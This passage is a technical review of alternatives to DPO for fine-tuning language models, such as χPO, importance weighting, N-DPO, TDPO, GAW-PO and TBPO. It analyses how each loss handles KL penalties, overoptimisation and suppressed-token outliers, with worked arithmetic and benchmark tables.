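IPO changes the reward but keeps the KL penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) consider that penalty too weak to prevent overoptimisation, so they change it in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

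Their argument starts from where the preference data come from. If the reference model wrote the responses, training can learn an implicit reward that is accurate on average for the reference model's outputs. But the trained model writes different outputs, and the reward may be badly wrong for those. Let ρ be the ratio of a response's trained probability to its reference probability, e^ℓ(y). The chi-squared divergence is

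$$\chi^2=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}\big[(\rho-1)^2\big]$$

Huang and colleagues prove that if the reward has a mean squared error of ε² on the reference model's outputs, its average error on the trained model's outputs is at most about √((1 + χ²)ε²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the trained model from the reference model. Unlike the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence therefore measures how much a reward error can grow as the model moves away from the reference model.

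Their method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi{\rm PO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(\rho_w)-\beta\phi(\rho_l)\big]\Big),\qquad \phi(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho$$

DPO uses log ρ alone. The extra ρ comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the clip keeps the difference within twice the largest possible reward. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which is kept because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards could no longer be recovered from the ratio.

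One of their examples shows the difference. It has four answers, with the reference probabilities given in the table, and a dataset of ten comparisons. About one time in eight, neither of the two rare answers appears in the data, so there is no evidence about which of them is good, and training may favour the wrong one. The last two columns give the resulting policies at β = 0.1, calculated with their formulas.

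| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | under 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO also lowers the probability of the safe answer, which did appear in the data, while χPO raises it. Huang and colleagues see the drop under DPO as one way likelihood displacement arises.

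Comparing the methods at a single β exaggerates the difference between them. With the best β for each, the average true reward would be about 0.34 for DPO and 0.37 for χPO. χPO's advantage grows when there are more preference comparisons and the rare answers become rarer in proportion, because its shortfall against the safe answer shrinks much faster than DPO's.

### Which outliers the chi-squared penalty restrains

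Huang and colleagues also bound how much the optimal policy can change a response's probability when rewards lie between 0 and R. A KL penalty allows the probability to rise by a factor of about e^(R/β), while the mixed penalty limits the rise to a factor of about 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL factor is 22,000 and the mixed factor is 11. But both penalties allow the probability to fall by a factor of up to e^(R/β), so at R = 1 and β = 0.01 either optimum can lower a response's log-probability by 100 nats.

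The two tokens from the earlier reverse-KL example show the same asymmetry. Even with the factor of ½ in the definition above, the chi-squared penalty penalises the promoted token hundreds of times more heavily than the KL does (about 1,250 against 3.9), but it penalises the suppressed token no more heavily.

When training lowers the log-probabilities of both responses, as it often does, the χPO loss is almost identical to the DPO loss. For example, if the log-ratios are −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one, both values of ρ are close to zero, and the difference in φ is 10.007, compared with 10 in DPO. But if the chosen response's log-probability rises 6 nats above the reference and the rejected one's doesn't change, φ(ρ_w) increases by 408. At β = 0.01 this is enough to make the gradient small, while DPO would need a margin of about 400 nats. χPO can therefore avoid pushing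 down the rejected tokens, but only if training can easily raise the probability of the chosen response.

### What the guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any comparison policy that the data cover well. The shortfall in true reward is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, the average of ρ over that policy's own outputs. In earlier theory, the shortfall of methods like DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent, so DPO may fail even when the data cover a good policy.

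The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the reference model generated both responses, and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The best β also depends on C, which a developer doesn't know. With a β that doesn't depend on C, the shortfall scales with C/√n instead.

The larger problem for language models is the size of C. The average of ρ over a policy's outputs is at least the exponential of its reverse KL, so a policy 15 nats from the reference has a C of at least 3 million. A model can easily move 15 nats when responses are hundreds of tokens long. Because the number of pairs required grows in proportion to C, the theorem guarantees little about a run on 60,000 pairs of long responses, though it does explain why the chi-squared penalty should help.

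### Importance weights

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, keep DPO's reward and penalty but change how much each pair counts. They begin by expanding the loss around a margin of zero:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta m}{2}+\frac{\beta^2m^2}{8}$$

The linear term increases the margin and the squared term limits it. If the responses were sampled from the model being trained, the squared term's gradient would on average be proportional to that of a reverse KL penalty. DPO trains on fixed responses, so this no longer holds once the model has changed. The squared term can then lower the probability of both responses and shift it to text outside the data. In a problem with four possible answers, the gradients of the squared term and the KL penalty pointed in similar directions at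 large β, but their similarity fell quickly at small β and could become negative.

Their correction multiplies the loss of each pair by an importance weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm IS}=-w\,\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad w=\min\!\big(e^{\ell(y_w)+\ell(y_l)},\,\epsilon\big)$$

The exponential is the pair's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Weighting by this ratio turns an average over the reference model's responses into one over the trained model's. The cap ε prevents a few pairs from dominating. The printed equation has a maximum instead of a minimum, but the text describes an upper limit. The best cap in the paper's tests was e, or about 2.7.

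Of the response-level losses, this one reacts most strongly to suppressed tokens. If a rejected token's log-probability falls by 10 nats and nothing else changes, the pair's weight shrinks by a factor of 22,000, so the pair almost stops influencing training. A rise in the chosen response's log-probability can offset the fall, but only up to that response's maximum. However, the weight depends on the total, so 200 tokens that each fall by 0.05 nats reduce it just as much.

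When responses are long, the weight is very sensitive to small changes in token probability. If a pair has 600 tokens and each becomes 1% less likely, the weight falls to about 0.0025. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, and compared this to early stopping. With long responses, the model may stop learning from most pairs before it has learned much.

### Results at a weak KL penalty

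Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Reddit summaries, where responses are short. As in Gao's experiments, a larger reward model replaced human judges, labelling the training pairs and later scoring the summaries. They trained for two passes at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The comparison included χPO, DPO with a length penalty, and DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning loss.

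At β = 0.01, all the earlier methods except χPO overoptimised, peaking after 30–40% of the data and then getting worse as their KL divergence grew. The importance-weighted model kept improving or stayed level, and its KL divergence ended much lower, levelling off at about 30 nats without a validation set. At β = 0.1, the weighted model moved further from the reference than the other methods did and achieved a better win rate, so the weights do not always keep the model closer to the reference.

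The KL figures are approximate because they come from the noisy estimator that adds a correction to each log-ratio. The printed formula also inverts the ratio in that correction, which would overstate the divergence if the code did the same.

They then trained for one pass at β = 0.05 on dialogues and on UltraFeedback. The dialogue column gives the win rate (%) against the dataset's chosen responses. MT-Bench is a set of conversational questions scored out of 10.

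| Method | Dialogues | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

The gains over DPO are small. On AlpacaEval 2 the standard error is about 0.8 points, so only the length-penalised model clearly differs from DPO. On dialogues the weighted method beat DPO by 2.9 points, more than the variation between random seeds, but each seed used only 256 prompts. χPO did worse than DPO on dialogues and MT-Bench, although it had resisted overoptimisation on summaries.

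The advantage therefore appears mainly where plain DPO collapses. Nguyen and colleagues did not test models larger than 3 billion parameters. The weights also assume that the reference model wrote the responses, but several other models wrote those in UltraFeedback.

### Keeping probability on the training responses

If the main symptom is that chosen responses lose probability, a developer can penalise the drop directly. The simplest way is to add −α log π_θ(y_w | x) to the DPO loss. This term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, weighted by α. DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) instead adds a penalty when the chosen response's probability falls below its value under the reference model.

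Both terms limit displacement of the chosen response, but neither limits how far the probability of the rejected response can fall. Even a chosen response whose total probability has not changed can contain tokens with outlying log-ratios.

Im and colleagues proposed a third option, N-DPO, which protects the pair as a whole. It uses the length-normalised probability of a response, π̄(y) = π(y | x)^(1/|y|), which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The loss is DPO with length-normalised log-ratios plus the penalty

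$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w)+\bar\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

The loss adds no penalty when training moves probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, but it does when their total probability changes. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the total for A and B fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when probability moved to the unseen answer C, which gives a penalty of 0.72λ. The outcome that left C at 0.3 has no penalty.

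Large changes to single tokens barely affect the penalty when responses are long. Suppose both responses have 300 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.5 per token. If every chosen token rises by 0.1 nats and three rejected tokens fall by 10 nats each, the margin is 60 nats but the penalty is about 0.00002λ.

Im and colleagues compared N-DPO with the other two options on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, followed by the change in average score across seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

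| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 |
| DPO | 23.66 (−2.80) | 21.72 (−3.25) | 8.96 (−1.58) |
| DPO with supervised loss | 20.11 (+3.88) | 4.12 (+0.53) | 2.69 (−4.89) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.22 (+0.81) | 15.92 (+1.38) | 4.42 (+1.28) |
| N-DPO | 25.48 (−0.98) | 24.97 (+3.04) | 9.88 (+0.72) |

DPO-Positive avoided the benchmark losses but left AlpacaEval 2 scores unchanged or lower. The penalty may have been too strong, but Im and colleagues do not list the settings they used for it. The supervised loss gave erratic results. Its collapse on Llama may not be typical, because the paper reports two very different scores for that model on the older AlpacaEval 1, 76.4 and 93.5. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a supervised loss is not enough to prevent overoptimisation in general.

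### How much of the N-DPO gain comes from the penalty

N-DPO had the best AlpacaEval 2 score on all three models, and its benchmark scores either fell less than DPO's or rose. But the tuned settings favour it. N-DPO used about three times DPO's learning rate on every model. DPO's best β was always the lowest value in the search (0.03, 0.01 and 0.03), so a lower value might have improved the baseline. N-DPO's β of 1 or 3 applies to length-normalised log-ratios, and for 300-token responses it corresponds to about 0.003 or 0.01 in plain DPO.

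Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty, which separates its effect from that of length normalisation. Without the penalty, the AlpacaEval 2 scores were 20.21 for Mistral, 28.50 for Llama and 7.34 for OLMo, compared with 22.10, 29.41 and 8.02 for N-DPO in the same test, so the penalty added 0.7 to 1.9 points. However, these N-DPO scores differ from those in the main comparison by 1.9 to 4.4 points, and the Llama model without the penalty scored higher than the Llama N-DPO model in the main comparison. Differences between runs or evaluations are therefore at least as large as the penalty's effect.

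The choice of λ seems to matter little. Raising it from 0.025 to 0.1 reduced reward margins by 8–11%. In Mistral, the implicit reward's accuracy on UltraFeedback fell only from 84.6% to 83.3%, still above plain DPO's 80.7%.

Im and colleagues argue that the penalty mainly reduces outliers, because rare tokens dominate its gradient. This relies on the same 1/π argument that fails for DPO, and the measurements are mixed. In Llama, the lowest log-ratio in each response moved closer to zero. The other two models show no such clear improvement:

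| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, N-DPO | OLMo, DPO | OLMo, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-ratio, all tokens | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| Outlier threshold | −2.0 | −3.3 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| Outliers | 4.9% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Mean log-ratio, outliers | −4.09 | −6.02 | −5.90 | −4.55 |
| Lowest log-ratio | −22.6 | −40.3 | −57.4 | −27.9 |

Mistral's outliers became more extreme, while OLMo's became milder but much more numerous. The thresholds for N-DPO are lower, so the percentages undercount the tokens below −2 in both N-DPO models. The average fall over all tokens also grew by 63% in Mistral and more than doubled in OLMo. The higher learning rate may explain part of this, and some of the extra fall may be on rejected responses.

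### Choosing a remedy

The right loss depends on which quantity is running away. The starting points in the table are suggestions based on the published settings and the arithmetic above. No one has compared all these losses in a single experiment.

| Symptom | Loss to try | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Margins keep growing after the win rate peaks | IPO | τ = 1/(2m), where m is the held-out margin in nats at the peak |
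| The model often writes text that the reference model almost never would | χPO | A new sweep over β, with the clip in place |
| A small β causes collapse, and the responses are short and come from the reference model | Importance weights | A cap of about 2.7 |
| Both responses lose probability to text outside the data | N-DPO | λ between 0.025 and 0.1, with β around 1 to 3 |
| Small benchmark losses matter more than better answers | DPO-Positive | A weak penalty, increased only if the chosen response still falls |

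If a DPO run's win rate peaked at a held-out margin of 60 nats, that would suggest a τ of about 0.008 for IPO, assuming the software uses a target margin of 1/(2τ). The same run is a fair baseline as long as its β grid extends low enough to show the win rate declining.

Each new loss needs its own sweep of the coefficient and the learning rate, because the same coefficient sets a different strength in each formula. The developer should also repeat the token-level measurement on the same held-out responses, with the same thresholds for every model. If the win rate recovers but the number of tokens below −10 does not fall, the new loss has probably fixed a response-level problem that the suppressed tokens may not have caused.

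If restoring a suppressed token's probability improves the answers, the loss has to treat tokens differently, so a response-level loss is a poor first choice. IPO and N-DPO can reach their optimum with that token still suppressed, χPO barely penalises the fall in its probability, and importance weighting protects the token only by stopping training on the whole pair.

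## Weighting or penalising individual tokens

Plain DPO pushes down a correct word in a rejected answer as hard as the mistake next to it, and so do losses that only change how DPO treats the whole response. Token-level methods try to treat correct and mistaken tokens differently. Some put a KL term on every position or vary the strength of the KL penalty between positions. Others weight the token log-ratios before summing them, or penalise selected tokens. Another approach compares the two responses token by token instead of comparing their totals.

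Most of these methods are designed to improve benchmark scores, and any reduction in outlier tokens would be a side effect. The most direct evidence on a weak KL penalty comes from GAW-PO, a weighting method that Dutulescu and colleagues tested with β as low as 0.002.

### TDPO: a KL term at every position

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2024) applies the RLHF objective to one token at a time. At each position, the objective is the expected advantage of the model's next token minus β times the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. A token's advantage is its value Q, the total reward expected after choosing it, minus the average Q of tokens sampled from the reference model at that position.

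The optimal policy has the same form as before, so Q = βℓ_t + β log Z, where Z depends only on the text so far. Averaging ℓ_t over the reference model's next tokens gives minus the forward KL at that step, k_t. Subtracting the average value from Q therefore removes Z:

$$A_t=\beta\,(\ell_t+k_t)$$

Let K(y) be the sum of k_t over a response. Putting the summed advantages into the Bradley–Terry model gives the TDPO loss:

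$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm TDPO}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[m-(K(y_l)-K(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

The loss falls when the model stays close to the reference along the rejected response, but also when it moves away from the reference along the chosen one, which Zeng and colleagues did not want. Their second version, TDPO₂, treats K(y_w) as a constant when computing gradients and multiplies the KL difference by a coefficient α, which they set to 0.5.

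The earlier KL arithmetic can be used to work out how strongly this term restrains a single suppressed token. If a rejected token's probability has already fallen far, and the other tokens at that step have gained the lost probability in proportion to their own, then lowering its log-probability by another nat adds 1 to the margin and π_ref to K(y_l). The net gain is therefore 1 − απ_ref.

| Reference probability | Net gain per nat at α = 0.5 | Net gain per nat at α = 2 |
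|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.80 |

At α = 0.5, no token's probability stops falling, and a token that started at 5% keeps 98% of its downward push. At α = 2, the term tightly limits the fall of tokens that the reference model was sure of. A token that started at 90% would stop falling at 80%. This may be why Zeng and colleagues found the reward hard to optimise at larger values of α. The table is the same at every β, because β multiplies both the margin and the KL terms. A smaller β lets the difference between them grow further.

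Zeng and colleagues tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. With plain DPO at β = 0.1, the KL divergence grew much faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones. TDPO₂ slowed this growth and reached a higher reward at the same divergence. The divergence is a sum over the vocabulary and the response, so these results cannot show whether the lowest token log-ratios rose.

In a second experiment, on dialogues with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, TDPO₂ produced more varied answers than DPO and matched the preferences in the data more often (67.3% against 59.4%). Later comparisons are less favourable. *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes taking token rewards from an existing model, found TDPO's scores very close to DPO's on three chat benchmarks. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that TDPO's average score across six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was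 0.9 points below DPO's with Mistral 7B and 1.7 points above it with Llama 3 8B.

### A different KL strength at each position

TDPO uses the same β at every position. If the coefficient at position t is β_t instead, each token's value under the optimal policy is β_tℓ_t plus a term that depends only on the text so far. A position with a larger coefficient therefore has more weight in the implicit reward.

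Christopoulou and colleagues follow this in SparsePO. They set β_t = βm_t, where the mask m_t is a number computed from the reference model's internal activations. One version averages the activations, and another passes them through a small network that learns during training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t\in y_w}m_t\ell_t-\sum_{t\in y_l}m_t\ell_t\Big]-\beta\big[D(y_w)-D(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

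where D(y) is the masked sum of the reverse KL at each position of y. The learned version can also use one mask for the log-ratios and a different one for D.

Christopoulou and colleagues describe this loss as equivalent to TDPO when every mask is 1, but TDPO discourages divergence along the rejected response, while the sign of D(y_l) in the printed formula rewards it. Averaging the token values over the trained model's tokens instead of the reference model's would explain the difference. A developer who wants to restrain rejected tokens should check the sign and the direction of the KL in the code before using it.

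They tested values of β from 0.01 to 20 on the film-review task. At the low end, the reward mask switched off most tokens while the KL mask left most active, so the KL term dominated the loss. The learned masks allowed much larger KL divergences than any other method in the comparison, with little or no loss of reward. The method is designed to let some tokens move far from the reference, so it is a poor choice for shrinking log-ratios.

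SparsePO's benefits also depend on the task. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on dialogues, every preference method lowered the average of seven scores across six benchmarks. The average fell from 7.22 before training to 5.74 with DPO and 6.65 with the best version of SparsePO. On code, DPO matched or beat SparsePO on one of two benchmarks. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that it is hard to say which tokens make a program correct, whereas a few words usually decide whether a review is positive.

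Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, also vary β by position, but they update the variation throughout training. They set β_t = β/c_t, call c_t the token's credit, and use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm Se}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t\in y_w}c_t\ell_t-\sum_{t\in y_l}c_t\ell_t\Big]\Big)$$

A small network sets each token's credit from the size of its implicit reward, βℓ_t, and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible. Credits average 1 within each response. If each token's implicit reward is a noisy measurement of its true reward, the total is least noisy when each token's credit is proportional to its true reward divided by the variance of its noise. Zhao and colleagues use the size of the implicit reward in place of the true reward, and the entropy as a guide to the variance.

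The loss does not match the coefficient it is supposed to implement. With β_t = β/c_t, the token's value is βℓ_t/c_t, so the loss should divide the log-ratio by the credit, but it multiplies them instead. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is an approximation, but the reason they give is that the position-specific Z terms no longer cancel. In practice, the loss acts as a weighting scheme that pushes hardest on the tokens that have already moved most.

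In the eight-token example, the fifth token has a log-ratio of −9.0 and the other seven have log-ratios between −0.7 and 0.2. If credits were proportional to the size of the log-ratio, the fifth token would get a credit of 6.8 and the other seven would share 1.2. In a rejected response, the loss would then push the outlier down almost seven times as hard as DPO does. The learned network could reduce this effect, especially where the reference model was uncertain.

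Se-DPO beat DPO on two chat benchmarks that compare a model's answers with a stronger model's. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and one of two sets of preference labels, its win rate was 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.8% for DPO, and 43.3% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, against 36.2%. But its MT-Bench score was 6.9, compared with 8.2 for DPO and 7.9 before training. The other set of labels gave the same pattern, with an MT-Bench score of 7.4 for Se-DPO. This conflict between benchmarks is a reason to look for damage, but the scores do not show what happened to the outlier tokens.

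Zhao and colleagues also tracked which tokens had the highest credit. Of the tokens in the top fifth early in training, only 33.6% were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. If other weighting schemes behave similarly, weights computed once before training could be badly out of date by the end.

### Weights and penalties on selected tokens

*TIS-DPO* (2024) estimates each token's importance by comparing two extra models, π⁺, which favours high-reward tokens, and π⁻, which favours low-reward ones:

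$$a_t=\log\pi^+(y_t)-\log\pi^-(y_t),\qquad w_t=k\,e^{\mu\min(U,\,\max(L,\,a_t))}$$

Both models score the token after the same preceding text. The minimum and maximum keep a_t between L and U so that a few tokens cannot dominate. Dutulescu and colleagues, who used TIS-DPO as a baseline, trained one extra model with DPO and the other with the preferences reversed. They set μ to 1 or −1, presumably 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones, and set L to −0.5 and U to 1.5. With these limits, the largest weight in a response can be at most e² (about 7.4) times the smallest.

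The clamp limits the ratio between the two extra models but not the trained model's log-ratios, so training still pushes down a rejected token with a log-ratio of −50, scaled by a fixed weight. Dutulescu and colleagues did not include TIS-DPO in their β sweep, so their results don't show whether it also collapses at the β values where plain DPO does. In the *TokenRatio* comparison, its answers were the least varied of all the methods, with the lowest entropy and the most repetition across samples.

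Yoon and colleagues propose ConfPO, which needs no extra models because it selects critical tokens using the confidence of the model being trained. The earlier analysis of the 2(1 − p) gradient suggests that such a filter can skip predictable tokens but cannot identify which of the others will become outliers.

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, leave the DPO loss intact and add a penalty on "high-risk" tokens in the rejected response. The risk of a token is r_t = g(ℓ_t), where g is a function that cannot be negative, such as max(0, ℓ_t). A token counts as high-risk if r_t is at least

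$$\tau=\mathrm{median}(r_t)+\kappa\,\mathrm{median}\,|r_t-\mathrm{median}(r_t)|$$

and the penalty is the average risk of these tokens, multiplied by a strength that increases during training.

Despite its name, the penalty does not correct outliers among the suppressed tokens. It assigns high risk to rejected tokens that the trained model makes more likely than the reference did, and pushes their probability down. Suppressed tokens have a risk of zero. In the eight-token example, max(0, ℓ_t) gives risks of 0.2 and 0.1 for two tokens and 0 for the other six, including the one at −9.0. The median is 0, and so is the threshold, whatever the value of κ. All eight tokens then count as high-risk, so the selection excludes none. The same happens in any rejected response in which more than half of the tokens have become less likely, which DPO tends to produce.

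Ji and Wan report that average risk fell from 0.41 to 0.25 on one dataset and from 0.47 to 0.31 on another, but this risk measures only the rises on rejected tokens. They give no value for β, and their equations use it as the KL coefficient in one place and as its inverse in another. Their plain DPO baseline wins 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while Zhao and colleagues got about 41% with Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of the two main models Ji and Wan used. Such a large gap between baselines makes the reported gain of 10.6 points hard to interpret.

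### How GAW-PO weights rejected tokens

Dutulescu and colleagues start from the observation that a rejected answer often contains correct steps, facts and formatting that a good answer also needs. Their loss leaves the chosen response alone and weights each token of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm GAW}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\ell(y_w)-\sum_{t\in y_l}w_t\ell_t\Big]\Big)$$

The weight depends on what lowering the token would do to the chosen response. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters is the direction of change that makes the token more likely. If this direction agrees with the one that makes the chosen response more likely, pushing the token down also works against the chosen response, and the token should get a small weight. The calculation has four steps:

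1. For each pair, add up the gradients of the chosen tokens, dividing each by 2(1 − p) so that a few surprising tokens do not dominate the sum.
2. Average these sums over the whole dataset to get a general direction for good answers.
3. For each rejected token, take the dot product of its gradient with the direction from its own pair and with the general direction, and keep the larger one as the score s_t.
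4. Divide the scores by the largest absolute score in the response and apply a sigmoid to the negated result:

$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A separate gradient for every token over all 7 billion parameters of a model would be far too large to compute. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore attach an adapter, a set of about 160 million parameters derived from the model's own weight matrices, and compute gradients only for those parameters. Forward-mode differentiation gives the dot products for a whole response in one pass, without storing any token's gradient. The researchers then discard the adapter and train the full model with the token weights fixed.

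The formula limits the weights to between 0.27 and 0.73, because the input to the sigmoid lies between −1 and 1. The paper, however, describes them as lying between 0 and 1, with conflicting tokens close to 1. For example, three tokens with scores of 4, 0 and −2 get weights of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. Every rejected token therefore gets a weaker push than in plain DPO, and the strongest push in a response is at most 2.7 times the weakest.

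Within this range, the examples in the paper look sensible. One prompt asked for a data array and no other text, and the rejected answer opened with a code fence. The fence got a high weight there, but a low one in an answer to another prompt that had no such instruction. In a chemistry question, the word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. These three examples were selected, so they illustrate the method but cannot measure its accuracy.

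### What the controls show at β = 0.002

In the sweep described earlier, GAW-PO and plain DPO behaved similarly at large β. Below 0.02, DPO collapsed, while GAW-PO kept improving and averaged 47.82 over the 11 benchmarks at 0.002. Because this was the lowest β in the grid, the best β for GAW-PO may be lower.

Two controls at β = 0.002 show how much of this depends on choosing the right tokens. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average GAW-PO weight. The other drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for each token. The table shows three-run means for three programming benchmarks and for benchmarks of reasoning (BBH), general knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (MATH).

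| Benchmark | Before training | GAW-PO | Constant 0.489 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (code) | 68.84 | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 56.38 | 59.11 | 55.85 | 54.20 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.30 | 30.01 | 28.01 | 26.15 |
| BBH | 44.40 | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
| MMLU | 66.75 | 69.98 | 68.03 | 67.86 |
| MATH | 67.70 | 76.63 | 76.71 | 76.61 |
| Average of all 11 | 39.86 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

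The constant weight provides about three-quarters of GAW-PO's gain over the starting model, without using any information about which tokens matter. Gradient-based weights add another 2.1 points. The three code benchmarks account for about four-fifths of that increase, and HumanEval+ alone for more than half. On MATH, all three weightings are equal within the noise.

HumanEval+ scores also vary a lot with small changes to the method. Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the general direction with several directions for different groups of answers. The HumanEval+ score fell to 63.0 with two groups, about the same as with the constant weight, and was 75.6 with four. The score on MBPP+, which also tests short Python programs, changed by about two points. A change in answer formatting could cause the large HumanEval+ changes, so the result needs checking before anyone treats it as a difference in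 programming ability.

The random control is also imperfect. Its weights range from 0 to 1, so they vary more than GAW-PO's, and the extra variation may cause some of its deficit. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights among the tokens of each response would test the choice of tokens more cleanly.

### Why a constant weight helps so much

With a constant weight w on the rejected response, the quantity inside the loss splits into two parts:

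$$\ell(y_w)-w\,\ell(y_l)=w\,m+(1-w)\,\ell(y_w)$$

The margin now gets about half the weight, and the chosen response's own log-ratio gets the other half. The stability has to come from weighting the two responses differently, not from scaling down the margin. A weight of 0.489 on both responses would be plain DPO at β ≈ 0.001, and DPO had already collapsed at a higher β.

In the pair about the capital of Australia, the end marker lost 0.69 nats in both responses. These drops cancelled in the margin, so they did not affect the DPO loss. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected response, the same drops lower the margin by 0.35 and raise the loss. The weighting therefore discourages lowering the probability of both responses together, which is how likelihood displacement starts.

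At β = 0.002, the sigmoid weight stays near one half until the margin reaches hundreds of nats. Until then, training raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l) about half as strongly, which is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a weak push away from the rejected ones. The paper lacks a control with a weight of 0 on the rejected response, which would show how much of the improvement comes from imitating the chosen answers and how much from the comparison. Dutulescu and colleagues also tested only one constant, so a tuned one might close more of the gap to GAW-PO.

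The weights do not limit how far a token's log-ratio can fall. They reduce the downward push on a rejected token by a factor of w_t, but the push remains positive however far the log-ratio has fallen. With a weight of 0.5, a token's log-ratio also has to fall 20 nats to contribute as much to the loss as a 10-nat fall does in DPO. Dutulescu and colleagues do not report token log-ratios, so it is unclear whether GAW-PO avoided collapse with fewer outliers or only with less harmful ones.

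### Limits of the GAW-PO evidence

The GAW-PO preprint covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one preference dataset. Its 11 benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so it provides no evidence about open-ended chat, where Liu and colleagues measured the damage from a small β. The method computes its weights from the starting model and keeps them fixed, although the gradients change during training.

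The main comparison, at β = 0.1, is also weaker evidence than the sweep. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, against 41.02 for DPO and 41.34 for TIS-DPO, but it used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times that of most baselines. GAW-PO and DPO performed similarly at this β in the sweep, where they had the same learning rate, so GAW-PO's 0.97-point lead over DPO may come from the learning rate. This problem does not affect GAW-PO's advantage at β = 0.002.

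Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run. That is a lot of compute for a single run, but the same weights can be reused in every later run on that dataset. Computing them would add 14% to the roughly 440 GPU-hours needed for the 11-run sweep of β and learning rate suggested earlier.

### Comparing the responses token by token

All the losses above still feed one total into one sigmoid. The method in *TokenRatio*, called TBPO, assumes instead that the preference holds at each position. Given the two partial responses so far, it models the probability that the chosen response's next token is better than the rejected one's as

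$$p_t=\sigma\big(S(y^w_{t})-S(y^l_{t})\big)$$

where S is the token's value or its advantage. Since the two tokens follow different texts, a correction v_t is needed for the difference between those texts. One version of TBPO learns it with a small network, and the other estimates it from KL divergences. The method then works with the ratio

$$R_t=\exp\!\big(-\beta\,(\ell^w_t-\ell^l_t-\log v_t)\big)$$

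and averages a loss on R_t over the positions of the shorter response. With a logistic loss, each position contributes log(1 + R_t), which is DPO's loss applied to a single pair of tokens.

Unlike the other methods, a logistic loss at each position reduces the push on outliers. DPO pushes a rejected token down equally hard however far its probability has already fallen. With the per-position loss, a large gap at one position reduces the push there and nowhere else. The useful range of β also changes. The push fades when β times the gap reaches about 4, so at β = 0.1 the gap can reach about 40 nats at each position, which is what DPO allows for the whole pair. Limiting each position to about 4 nats would take a β near 1.

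TBPO does not use the logistic loss, however. It uses a family of losses with a parameter λ, for which the slope with respect to log R_t is proportional to

$$R_t^{\,1+\lambda}+R_t^{-\lambda}$$

As the gap widens, R_t approaches zero. If λ is between −1 and 0, both terms shrink and the push fades. If λ is positive, the second term grows without limit, and the loss pushes hardest at the positions where the tokens are already furthest apart. A developer who tries TBPO to control outliers should therefore start with a negative λ or the logistic loss.

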